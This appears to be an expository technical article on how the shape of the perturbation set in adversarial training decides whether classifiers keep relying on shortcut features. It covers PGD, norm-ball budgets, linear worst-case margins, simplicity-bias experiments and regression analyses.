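# How the shape of the perturbation set decides whether adversarial training removes shortcut features

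## Adversarial training, perturbation sets and shortcut features

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on deliberately altered versions of its training data. For each training example, a search routine called "the adversary" looks for the small change to the input that most increases the model's error. The training procedure then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the changed input. The method grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that look unchanged to a person but that a trained neural network misclassifies.

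Adversarial training requires a choice of which input changes count as small. These changes form the perturbation set, from which the adversary can choose. The usual set treats all input features alike, so every pixel may change by the same amount. A designer can instead let some features change a lot and hold others fixed, which affects which features the trained model uses.

Models often pick up shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but that nobody wants the model to depend on, such as the background of a photograph. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training removes such features, leaves them in place or makes the model depend on them more. The shape of the perturbation set explains much of the disagreement.

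### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. Let x be an input, y its label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for the θ that solves

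min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to the input, S is the perturbation set and E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is the adversary's job, and the outer minimum is the trainer's.

This formula changes the input but keeps the label fixed, so choosing S means assuming that no change in S alters the correct label. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) list this as the main assumption behind the method. The worked example below includes a case where it is false.

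For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random point inside the set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, its sign gives the direction that makes the prediction worse.
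3. Move every pixel a small fixed distance α in that direction.
4. If the result lies outside the set, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train on the final point as if it were ordinary data.

Steps 2 to 4 can be written as x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sgn ∇L ), where Π is the projection. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01 and let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran 7 steps of size 2 and let each pixel change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

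Step 5 needs justification because the worst input changes whenever the model does. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the case for the procedure is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a gradient-based search will rarely find a much worse input, though it doesn't prove that none exists. Their MNIST model classified 98.8% of unmodified test digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. For their CIFAR-10 model, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%.

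### Balls, budgets and weights

Most perturbation sets are balls: all changes δ whose size, according to some norm, is at most ε. Three norms dominate.

- In an **ℓ∞ ball** every feature may move by up to ε, and all of them may do so at once.
- In an **ℓ2 ball** the ordinary Euclidean length of δ may not exceed ε.
- In an **ℓ1 ball** the absolute changes may not add up to more than ε.

With two features and ε = 0.3, these are a square, a disc and a diamond. In all three, the adversary can move a single feature by up to 0.3. If it moves both features equally, it can move each by up to 0.3 in the square, about 0.21 in the disc and 0.15 in the diamond. All three are uniform sets, because swapping the two features leaves each set unchanged.

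A shaped perturbation set can allow larger changes to some features than to others. In the simplest version, each feature i has its own budget ε_i, and the adversary must keep |δ_i| ≤ ε_i. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue for such sets in malware detection, credit scoring and spam filtering, where a uniform ball can produce inputs that could not occur. Their supplement gives a toy example with two classes of points in a plane. A disc of radius 0.5 around each point gives enough protection horizontally but too little vertically. A radius of 0.8 gives enough vertical protection, but regions of opposite classes then overlap horizontally, which lowers accuracy on unmodified points. Limits of 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically avoid both problems.

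Many papers express the same idea through a weighted norm, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a diagonal matrix with one weight per feature. If the adversary moves only feature i, it can move it by up to ε/Ω_ii. A large weight therefore means a small budget, which is easy to get backwards. With ε = 1, a weight of 10 lets a feature move by 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 lets it move by 10. An infinite weight freezes the feature. Tao and colleagues use images that stack a digit above a photograph, and give the photograph infinite weight so that only the digit can change.

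Even careful authors can confuse weights with budgets. For malware, Erdemir and colleagues describe a mask Ω with zeros at the features that an attacker cannot alter. If Ω were used as weights in the norm, those zeros would let these features move without limit. The training they describe perturbs only the other features, so the mask records which features may move, not their weights. It is safer to think in terms of budgets, meaning how far each feature may move, and to convert any weights into budgets first.

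The choice of perturbation set affects only the projection step of adversarial training, and the gradient steps stay the same. For a weighted norm, Erdemir and colleagues multiply δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖ whenever ‖Ωδ‖ exceeds ε. For separate budgets, the natural choice is to clip the perturbation of each feature to ±ε_i. If Ω has off-diagonal entries, the budgets apply to directions in input space instead of single features.

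### Shortcut, simple and core features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses the task of telling white swans from bears to separate two sources of information, colour and shape. Colour alone classifies nearly all the images correctly but fails on polar bears. Shape classifies almost all of them correctly, including polar bears, but requires a more complicated rule.

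Colour is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in training but the model is not meant to rely on it. Shape is the core feature because it still determines the label when the mix of images changes, for instance when the classifier is used in the Arctic. Colour is also a simple feature, but simplicity is a separate property, and in another task the simple feature could be the core one. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy available from that feature. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates the classes, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along it.

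"Feature" is harder to define. In the synthetic data of Shah and colleagues, a feature is a coordinate or a block of coordinates. This definition is clear but leaves out most of what people mean by a feature in a photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper on the same bias, attributes the practice of testing such claims on semi-synthetic images to the lack of a general and rigorous definition.

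Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, define a feature much more broadly, as any function from inputs to real numbers, such as how furry an image is. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst change in a specified perturbation set. The same feature can therefore be robust under one set and non-robust under another, and neither result shows whether it is a shortcut.

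Shah and colleagues test whether a model has stopped using a shortcut by replacing the shortcut in each test example with that of another example drawn at random, leaving the label and the rest of the input unchanged. The shortcut's values remain realistic but no longer carry information about the label. The model's accuracy on this data is its randomised accuracy. If it falls to 50% in a balanced two-class task, the model's correct answers depended on the shortcut. Here, a shortcut counts as removed if randomising it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Shah and colleagues also compare the model's raw scores before and after shuffling, which can reveal a dependence too weak to change any prediction.

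A harsher variant reverses the shortcut so that it always points to the wrong class. The accuracy of a model that relies on the shortcut then falls below chance, towards 0%.

Neither test measures robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs an adversary has perturbed within a stated set. A model can do perfectly on either test and have poor robust accuracy, or the reverse.

### What an attack costs a linear model

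For a linear classifier the adversary's best move has an exact formula, and the formula explains most of what follows. The model computes a score θ·x, the sum of its coefficients times the feature values, and predicts the class from the sign. With labels y = +1 or −1, the margin y(θ·x) is positive when the model is right and grows as it becomes more comfortably right. The usual classification losses fall as the margin rises, so the adversary only has to push the margin down. After a change δ it equals

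y θ·(x + δ) = y θ·x + y θ·δ.

The adversary has no influence on the first term. It wants the second to be as negative as possible, and with separate budgets it can treat the features one at a time. The best it can do with feature i is to use the whole budget ε_i in the direction that hurts, which lowers the margin by ε_i|θ_i|. Adding up over features gives

worst-case margin = y θ·x − Σ ε_i|θ_i|.

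For a ball in some norm the reduction is ε‖θ‖*, where ‖θ‖* is the dual norm of the coefficients, defined as the largest value that θ·u can reach when u has norm at most 1. This is little more than a name for the adversary's problem, but mathematicians worked out the dual norms long ago:

- Against an ℓ∞ ball the cost is ε Σ|θ_i|, because every feature moves by the full ε.
- Against an ℓ2 ball it is ε times the Euclidean length of θ. The adversary moves the input straight along θ, in the harmful direction.
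- Against an ℓ1 ball it is ε max|θ_i|. The adversary spends everything on the feature with the largest coefficient.
- Against a weighted ball it is ε times the dual norm of Ω⁻¹θ, as the supplement by Erdemir and colleagues derives. The weights enter upside down, in keeping with the warning above.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the norm-ball version for convex losses in general.

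The penalty depends only on the coefficients and the budgets, not on x. The designer sets the budgets in advance, and ε_i determines how heavily the coefficient of feature i is penalized. A large budget on a feature heavily penalizes using it, and this is the only reason a shaped set might remove a shortcut.

Adversarial training puts the penalty ε‖θ‖* inside the loss, whereas ordinary regularisation adds a penalty to the loss. In regression, for example, each data point contributes (|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖*)². The difference can be small in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted data on 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, and the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso, a standard method that penalises Σ|θ_i|.

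They also prove a stronger result for regression with more features than examples. For every perturbation budget ε below a threshold computable from the data, adversarial training returns the same model, the one with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data exactly. Below that threshold, the choice of norm therefore decides the solution.

This analysis doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks. For small budgets, one can treat a network as roughly linear around each input and use its gradient in place of θ, but the gradient varies from input to input, and the approximation gets worse as budgets grow. The linear rule is useful for making predictions about networks, but those predictions still need to be tested.

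### An example with two features

In a simple example, every input has two features, a shortcut equal to the label y and a core feature equal to 0.2y. Both predict the label perfectly, but the shortcut is five times as large. A linear model has coefficients θ_s on the shortcut and θ_c on the core feature, chosen to maximize the worst-case margin.

Doubling both coefficients would double the margin without changing any predictions, so we fix the scale by requiring (θ_s, θ_c) to have Euclidean length 1. This choice is natural because earlier results that Shah and colleagues cite show that gradient training of linear networks on separable data converges to the maximum-margin classifier.

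Without an adversary, the margin is θ_s + 0.2θ_c. It reaches its maximum of 1.02 when (θ_s, θ_c) is proportional to the feature strengths, at about (0.98, 0.20). The model uses both features but relies mostly on the shortcut.

**A budget of 0.3 on each feature.** Negative coefficients only lower the margin, so both can be taken as zero or more. The worst-case margin is then

(1 − 0.3)θ_s + (0.2 − 0.3)θ_c = 0.7θ_s − 0.1θ_c.

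Any weight on the core feature now lowers the worst-case margin, so the optimum is (1, 0), with a worst-case margin of 0.7, and the model uses only the shortcut. The adversary can move the core feature from 0.2 to −0.1, where it points to the wrong class, but can move the shortcut only from 1 to 0.7, where it still points to the right one. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the shortcut is the robust feature here and the core feature is the non-robust one. The assumption about labels also breaks down here. The core feature determines the class, so an input whose core feature has changed sign should arguably get the other label, but adversarial training keeps the old one.

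**Budgets of 1.1 on the shortcut and 0 on the core feature.** The worst-case margin becomes

(1 − 1.1)θ_s + 0.2θ_c = −0.1θ_s + 0.2θ_c.

Using the shortcut now lowers the worst-case margin, so the optimum is (0, 1), which uses only the core feature and has a worst-case margin of 0.2. The data and the model class are the same as before, and only the perturbation set has changed.

With an **ℓ2 ball**, the attack reduces the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the coefficients. That length is 1 for every candidate, so every margin falls by ε and the best direction remains (0.98, 0.20) for any radius. With ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is 0.72.

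The ℓ2 result has limited scope because it depends on measuring the coefficients and the attack in matching norms and on noise-free data. Ilyas and colleagues analyse an ℓ2 adversary on two noisy Gaussian classes. In their setting, the learned covariance shifts as ε grows, which in general also changes the direction of the classifier.

The ℓ1 ball with ε = 0.3 instead adds a penalty of 0.3 times the larger coefficient. The optimum is then about (0.96, 0.27), which is slightly less tilted towards the shortcut than with no adversary. When ε is 0.8 or more, the two coefficients are equal, but the model's predictions still follow the shortcut because it is five times as strong as the other feature. At least in this example, then, different "uniform" perturbation sets push the coefficients in different directions.

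| Perturbation set | Cost of the attack | Best (θ_s, θ_c) | Worst-case margin | Accuracy with the shortcut randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.98, 0.20) | 1.02 | 50% |
| 0.3 on each feature (ℓ∞ ball) | 0.3(\|θ_s\| + \|θ_c\|) | (1, 0) | 0.70 | 50% |
| ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.72 | 50% |
| ℓ1 ball, ε = 0.3 | 0.3 max(\|θ_s\|, \|θ_c\|) | (0.96, 0.27) | 0.73 | 50% |
| 1.1 on the shortcut, 0 on the core | 1.1\|θ_s\| | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 100% |

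The last column also shows why robust accuracy cannot replace the test of whether training removed the shortcut. Under the uniform budget of 0.3, the shortcut-only model classifies every perturbed input correctly, while the core-only model misclassifies them all. When the shortcut is random, the core-only model is always correct and the shortcut-only model performs at chance.

With the core feature kept fixed, the shortcut's budget can be raised gradually from 0. At a budget of 0.9, which covers nine tenths of the shortcut's strength, the best coefficients are 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.89 for the core feature. The shortcut's coefficient has shrunk by more than half, but randomised accuracy has not improved. The shortcut still contributes 0.45 to the score and the core feature only 0.18, so reversing the shortcut reverses every prediction. The core feature contributes more than the shortcut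 only once the budget passes 0.96, and the shortcut's coefficient reaches zero at 1.

### Roots in robust regression and feature deletion

The link between worst-case changes and penalties is older than adversarial training of deep networks. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) considered linear regression in which the total disturbance of each feature i across the whole data set is at most c_i. They proved that minimizing the worst-case error is equivalent to minimizing the length of the error vector plus Σ c_i|θ_i|, which is the Lasso when all the c_i are equal. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget instead, but the penalty has the same form.

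Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead let the adversary delete up to K features of each example by setting them to zero. In a toy test with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the rest, they deleted that feature from the test data with increasing probability. The error of a standard support vector machine rose, while that of their classifier, trained with K = 1, stayed roughly constant. Deletion moves a feature by exactly its own size. In the two-feature example above, it moves the shortcut by 1 and the core feature by 0.2, even though the adversary isn't told which is which. The best coefficients against one deletion are about (0.20, 0.98), the ordinary solution with its entries swapped. The two features then contribute equally to the score, so reversing the shortcut makes the score exactly zero.

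## The view that adversarial training leaves simple features in place

Shah and colleagues provide the main evidence that adversarial training leaves a network's reliance on simple features intact. They built datasets in which they knew which features predicted the label and how simple each one was. They trained networks on these data with and without an adversary, then shuffled the features group by group to see which ones the networks relied on.

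### Slabs and stacked images

The synthetic data combine two kinds of coordinate. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. In a k-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in k bands with gaps between them, so a decision boundary that separates them needs k − 1 linear pieces.

One dataset has a single linear coordinate and 49 that are 5-slabs. Another has a single 5-slab coordinate and 49 that are 7-slabs, to test whether networks prefer the simpler feature even when neither is linear. Each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues also rotate the data at random, so no single input variable corresponds to a feature.

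For a version with images, they stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with an automobile, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit is the simple feature and the photograph is the complex one. Both halves of the image predict the label, so the digit counts as a shortcut only if the designer wants a network that recognises vehicles.

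### Ordinary training uses only the simple feature

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the slab data without adversarial training. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced every network to chance performance. Shuffling all the complex coordinates at once left performance unchanged and the distribution of raw scores essentially the same. The results were the same when the data had 249 complex coordinates and only one simple one.

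Lack of data or capacity does not explain this. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. Changing the optimiser, activation function or scale of the initial weights made no difference, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training.

The networks preferred the linear coordinate even when this lowered their accuracy. In one dataset, they added noise to the linear coordinate so that a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while a network using any one of the 7-slab coordinates could still reach 100%. Across 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, the best networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data, and fell to 50% when the noisy linear coordinate was randomized.

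On the stacked images, four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) classified by the digit and ignored the photograph. GoogLeNet can tell the automobiles from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Adversarial training should encourage a network to use complex features as well as simple ones, because it favors large margins. A classifier that averages evidence from d coordinates has a margin that grows like √d, since an adversary has to move many coordinates to change the outcome, while a network that depends on one coordinate has a small margin however many others are available.

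### The slab data with an adversary

To test this, Shah and colleagues built a new dataset with ten 5-slab coordinates and ten 7-slab coordinates. They gave the more complex 7-slabs the larger margins, with gaps between bands 0.3 wide, compared with 0.1 in the 5-slabs. They report a margin of 0.30 for the best classifier that uses only the 5-slabs and about 0.62 for the best classifier that uses all the coordinates. A classifier robust to any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.62 therefore exists, and they state that their networks were large enough to represent it.

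They trained fully connected networks of depth 2 on 6,000 examples for 4,000 epochs, using PGD with an ℓ2 ball. The accuracies in the table were the same on clean and perturbed inputs.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Width 200 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 and above | 50% | 50% |

Where training succeeded, the networks became robust by combining several 5-slabs. An example at the edge of its band lies only 0.05 from the middle of the gap, so the adversary can easily defeat a network that uses a single 5-slab. If the network uses several, the adversary must divide its budget among them. Adversarial training changed the networks, but they used only the simple group. Randomising the 5-slabs reduced accuracy to 50%, while randomising the 7-slabs had no effect.

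At budgets of 0.3 and above, the 5-slabs no longer suffice, so a robust network has to use the 7-slabs. None of the networks learned to do so. They ended up at chance on both clean and perturbed inputs, and increasing the width further, to 2,000, did not help.

Shah and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that a robust classifier at these budgets must use both groups. Examples of opposite classes differ by at least 0.3 in each of the ten 7-slabs, so they lie at least 0.3 × √10 ≈ 0.95 apart, and a classifier that uses only the 7-slabs can be robust up to about 0.47. At budgets between 0.30 and 0.47, a network could in principle drop the simple features and still classify every perturbed example correctly.

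### The stacked images with an adversary

Shah and colleagues trained three of the four image networks on the stacked images, using an ℓ∞ ball with a budget of 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.1% |
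| ResNet50 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.2% |

The clean accuracies are those of adversarially trained networks. Shah and colleagues report that these networks still ignored the photograph and relied entirely on the digit, even though the training was a great success by the usual measure.

The evidence for that last claim is probably mislabeled. The relevant column is headed "CIFAR10-Randomized Accuracy" and contains values near 50%. Taken literally, this would mean that shuffling the photographs destroyed the networks' accuracy, the opposite of what the text concludes. The column probably shows accuracy with the digits shuffled, which would fit both the text and the results of ordinary training. The conclusion is plausible, but the published numbers support it only under that reading.

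### Out of reach, or not found?

Two problems could produce these results. The perturbation set may contain no change that makes the simple feature misleading, so training does not penalise the network for relying on it. Or the set may contain such a change and a robust alternative may exist, but the optimiser fails to find that alternative.

The stacked images support the first explanation. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 0.3 can dim a white stroke to 0.7 and brighten a black background to 0.3. The stroke is still brighter than the background, so a zero still looks like a zero. The photograph is much more fragile. Changes of only 8/255, about 0.03, made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model misclassify more than half of the images. A network that switched from the digit to the photograph would therefore become less robust under this set. Shah and colleagues argue that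 ignoring the photograph keeps robust accuracy below the best possible value, but the networks had at most two percentage points left to gain. Researchers later got networks to use the photograph by choosing a different perturbation set.

The slab runs with budgets below 0.30 fit the same explanation. The adversary could defeat any single 5-slab in the simple group, but not all ten together.

The runs at 0.3 and above support the second explanation. At these budgets the perturbation set reached the simple features and a robust classifier existed, but training did not find it. Shah and colleagues attribute this to "optimization-related issues". The networks performed at chance on clean data, so they made no effective use of any feature. These runs therefore don't show that adversarial training leaves networks relying on simple features, nor do they show what a successful run would have learned.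 The collapse of the narrow networks at 0.2 also suggests an optimisation problem, since the simple features were still enough at that budget and the wider networks found a robust solution.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) study how such collapses happen in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*. They first prove that for a linear model, a constant classifier is optimal when the budget is large enough. Every coefficient then goes to zero, as the shortcut's did at a budget of 1.1 in the two-feature example. This result cannot explain the slab collapse, because a classifier better than the constant one existed there.

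Liu and colleagues' results on deep networks fit the slab data better. On CIFAR-10 with a large perturbation budget, gradients were small at the start of training and the networks stayed near their initial weights. Adversarial training also favours "dead" units, which output zero whatever the input, because a perturbation cannot affect them. If every unit in a layer dies, no gradient can pass through it and the network remains a constant classifier. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets, the same combination that failed first on the slabs.

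Their remedy is to start with a budget near zero and raise it gradually. On MNIST with a final budget of 0.4, this lowered the error under the training attack from 8.6% to 6.6%, and under a separate attack that uses no gradients from 19.6% to 16.8%. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) similarly trains the first epochs at half the budget.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) found that adversarial training on MNIST from random weights failed at budgets above about 0.35. They then took a network already adversarially trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more epochs at 0.4. It correctly classified 98% of clean digits and 90% of digits perturbed by up to 0.4. Starting from a network with only ordinary training did not work. A robust solution at 0.4 evidently existed, but whether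 training reached it depended on the starting point.

The 90% may be too high, because Shaeiri and colleagues measured it with PGD alone. They also seemed to train networks successfully at budgets of 0.5 and above, where an adversary can turn every pixel the same grey and no classifier can beat chance. PGD must have missed the worst inputs there, and it may have missed some at 0.4.

Neither group used the slab data. Shah and colleagues describe a schedule for the learning rate but none for the budget, so a gradually rising budget might rescue their networks too. If it did, the networks would have to use the 7-slabs, though they might well keep using the 5-slabs too. One experiment that Shah and colleagues ran without an adversary suggests this. They started with a network that already relied on 7-slabs, added a linear coordinate to the data, and trained the network further. It kept some of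 its reliance on the 7-slabs but also came to use the linear coordinate.

### Why gradient descent learns the shortcut first

Shah and colleagues prove a version of their result for ordinary training. In their simplified data, one coordinate, the linear one, equals the label. A second coordinate, called a 3-slab, is 0 for the negative class and +1 or −1 at random for the positive class. The other coordinates are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, a network with one hidden layer classifies almost perfectly, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times those on the slab, where d is the number of coordinates.

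In the first few updates, the linear coordinate always has the same sign as the label, so every step adds a fixed amount to its weights. The slab coordinate is positive as often as it is negative, so its contributions nearly cancel, and each update to its weights is only about as large as the tiny weights already there. The network therefore fits the data before the slab weights grow much.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the process through all of training. In their data, every coordinate is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule), so neither is informative alone. A third coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. They analyse a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes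 each update from a small random batch of examples.

1. At first the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow geometrically, but the shortcut weights also receive a constant push about √d times larger.
2. The shortcut soon determines nearly every prediction. Most examples are now correct.
3. Correctly classified examples contribute exponentially less to the gradient as their margins grow. The XOR weights, which depend on those same examples for their signal, almost stop growing.

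At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This happens even when there is enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. When λ stays constant, simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the network can eventually learn XOR, but it keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. For an idealised single unit, they derive the rate at which the XOR weight catches up as 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when the shortcut fails in 10% of examples and 0.09 when it fails in 1%. In the slab data and the stacked images, the simple feature never disagrees with the label, so the pessimistic case applies.

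A compression argument leads to a similar conclusion. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of the model and of the labels given the model. A complex feature makes the model's description longer, so it is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more, which becomes more likely as the dataset grows. If the shortcut already predicts every label, a complex feature cannot shorten that description any further, and more data of the same kind will not change this.

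Besides simplicity, a feature's strength and how often it agrees with the label can affect how quickly a network learns it. In a simple model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the network learns the shortcut faster than the core feature exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α can be read as the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut has strength 1 and the core feature 0.2, the network learns the shortcut faster whenever it agrees with the label in more than 60% of examples.

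The choice of optimiser may also matter, though the evidence is mixed. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while the noise of small batches favours the core feature. Their analysis assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. It fits poorly with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose search included batches as small as four examples and still ended with networks that used only the simple feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser. In deep linear networks, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, strongest first, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. It is less clear whether this reduces reliance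 on shortcuts, and the paper cites a suggestion that faster learning can increase that reliance.

These proofs concern training without an adversary, so they explain why a network starts with the shortcut but do not show that it keeps the shortcut under attack. The linear penalty ε_i|θ_i| gives a rough idea of what an adversary changes. For a linear model early in training, a budget ε_i subtracts ε_i from the average push on the coefficient of feature i. The condition for learning the shortcut faster then becomes

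β_s(2α − 1) − ε_s > β_c − ε_c.

If the shortcut and the other feature have equal perturbation budgets, the budgets cancel and the shortcut keeps its advantage. Only a larger budget on the shortcut can give the other feature the advantage.

The XOR data pose a similar difficulty, because no uniform ℓ∞ budget makes the shortcut unusable while leaving XOR intact. Every coordinate has size 1, so a budget below 1 cannot change the sign of the shortcut, and a budget of 1 or more lets the adversary erase the shortcut and the XOR coordinates together. For budgets below 1 and λ above zero, the XOR rule is still the more accurate classifier under attack, but LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does not settle whether adversarial training would find it.

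## The view that uniform perturbation sets push models toward shortcuts

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied entirely on the simple feature even without an adversary, so adversarial training could not increase that reliance. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that uniform perturbation sets often push a model towards a shortcut that it would otherwise use little or not at all.

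Moayeri and colleagues contradicted the common belief that adversarial training discourages shortcuts. Several earlier papers had traced adversarial examples to features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can change. If shortcuts were features of this kind, adversarial training would discourage their use. Moayeri and colleagues point to other shortcuts, such as backgrounds, that can make a model harder to attack. In one of their experiments, an artificial colour shortcut raised accuracy under attack.

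### Linear regression with core and shortcut features

In their theoretical setting the label Y is a number, generated as

Y = θ_opt·X + W.

The inputs X are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and W is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w. Some features are core and the rest are shortcuts. The true coefficients θ_opt are zero on every shortcut, so shortcuts can help predict Y only through their correlation with the core features.

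An adversary may change the input by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε, and the loss is the squared error. Theorem 1 states that the average worst-case loss equals

L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, the one that gives the cost of an attack on a linear model. The constants are c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. The quantity σ_θ is the standard deviation of the prediction error on unperturbed inputs, with

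σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w².

The proof has four steps:

1. For a single example with prediction error r, the largest squared error the adversary can cause is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
2. Expanding the square gives r² + 2ε‖θ‖_q|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. Because X and W are Gaussian, r is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_θ. The average of r² is therefore σ_θ², and the average of |r| is c₁σ_θ.
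4. Substituting these averages and completing the square gives the formula.

With no adversary, ε is zero and the loss is σ_θ², which is minimized by θ_opt, whose coefficients ignore the shortcuts. When ε is positive, the loss also penalizes a large ‖θ‖_q, and the model may be able to reduce this norm by shifting some of its reliance to the shortcuts.

Moayeri and colleagues describe their analysis as a proof that adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts. The theorem establishes only the formula and that it is convex, so any local minimum is global. Whether the minimum uses a shortcut depends on Σ, ε and the norm, which they explore by solving the problem numerically.

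### Why the norm matters

A small example shows the role of the norm. Suppose a model predicts Y from one core feature with coefficient 1, and the data also contain a shortcut feature equal to the core feature plus a little noise. Changing the coefficients from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) moves half of the model's reliance to the shortcut and barely changes its predictions.

The table shows the attack penalty ‖θ‖_q before and after the move. In the last column, the copy is three times as large as the core feature, so a coefficient of 0.17 on the copy contributes about as much to the model's output as 0.5 on the core feature.

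| Adversary | Dual norm | All reliance on the core feature | Half on the copy | Half on a copy scaled up threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Largest coefficient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ℓ∞ | Sum of absolute coefficients | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary has a total budget to divide among the features. It can use the whole budget on one feature if the model relies only on that feature, but must split it if the model relies on several. Replacing one feature with k equally good copies therefore reduces the penalty to 1/k of its original value for ℓ1 and 1/√k for ℓ2. An ℓ∞ adversary can move every feature by the full ε at once, so spreading reliance over copies of the same size does not reduce the penalty.

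Against an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary, the model relies partly on the copy even though the copy's noise makes it slightly worse for prediction. If the model moves a small fraction t of its reliance to the copy, the penalty falls roughly in proportion to t, while the noise increases the squared error only in proportion to t². For small enough t, the penalty therefore falls by more than the error rises. This holds for any positive perturbation budget, unless the budget is so large that every coefficient goes to zero. Against an ℓ∞ adversary, moving reliance to the copy doesn't reduce the penalty but still increases the error, so the model doesn't use the copy.

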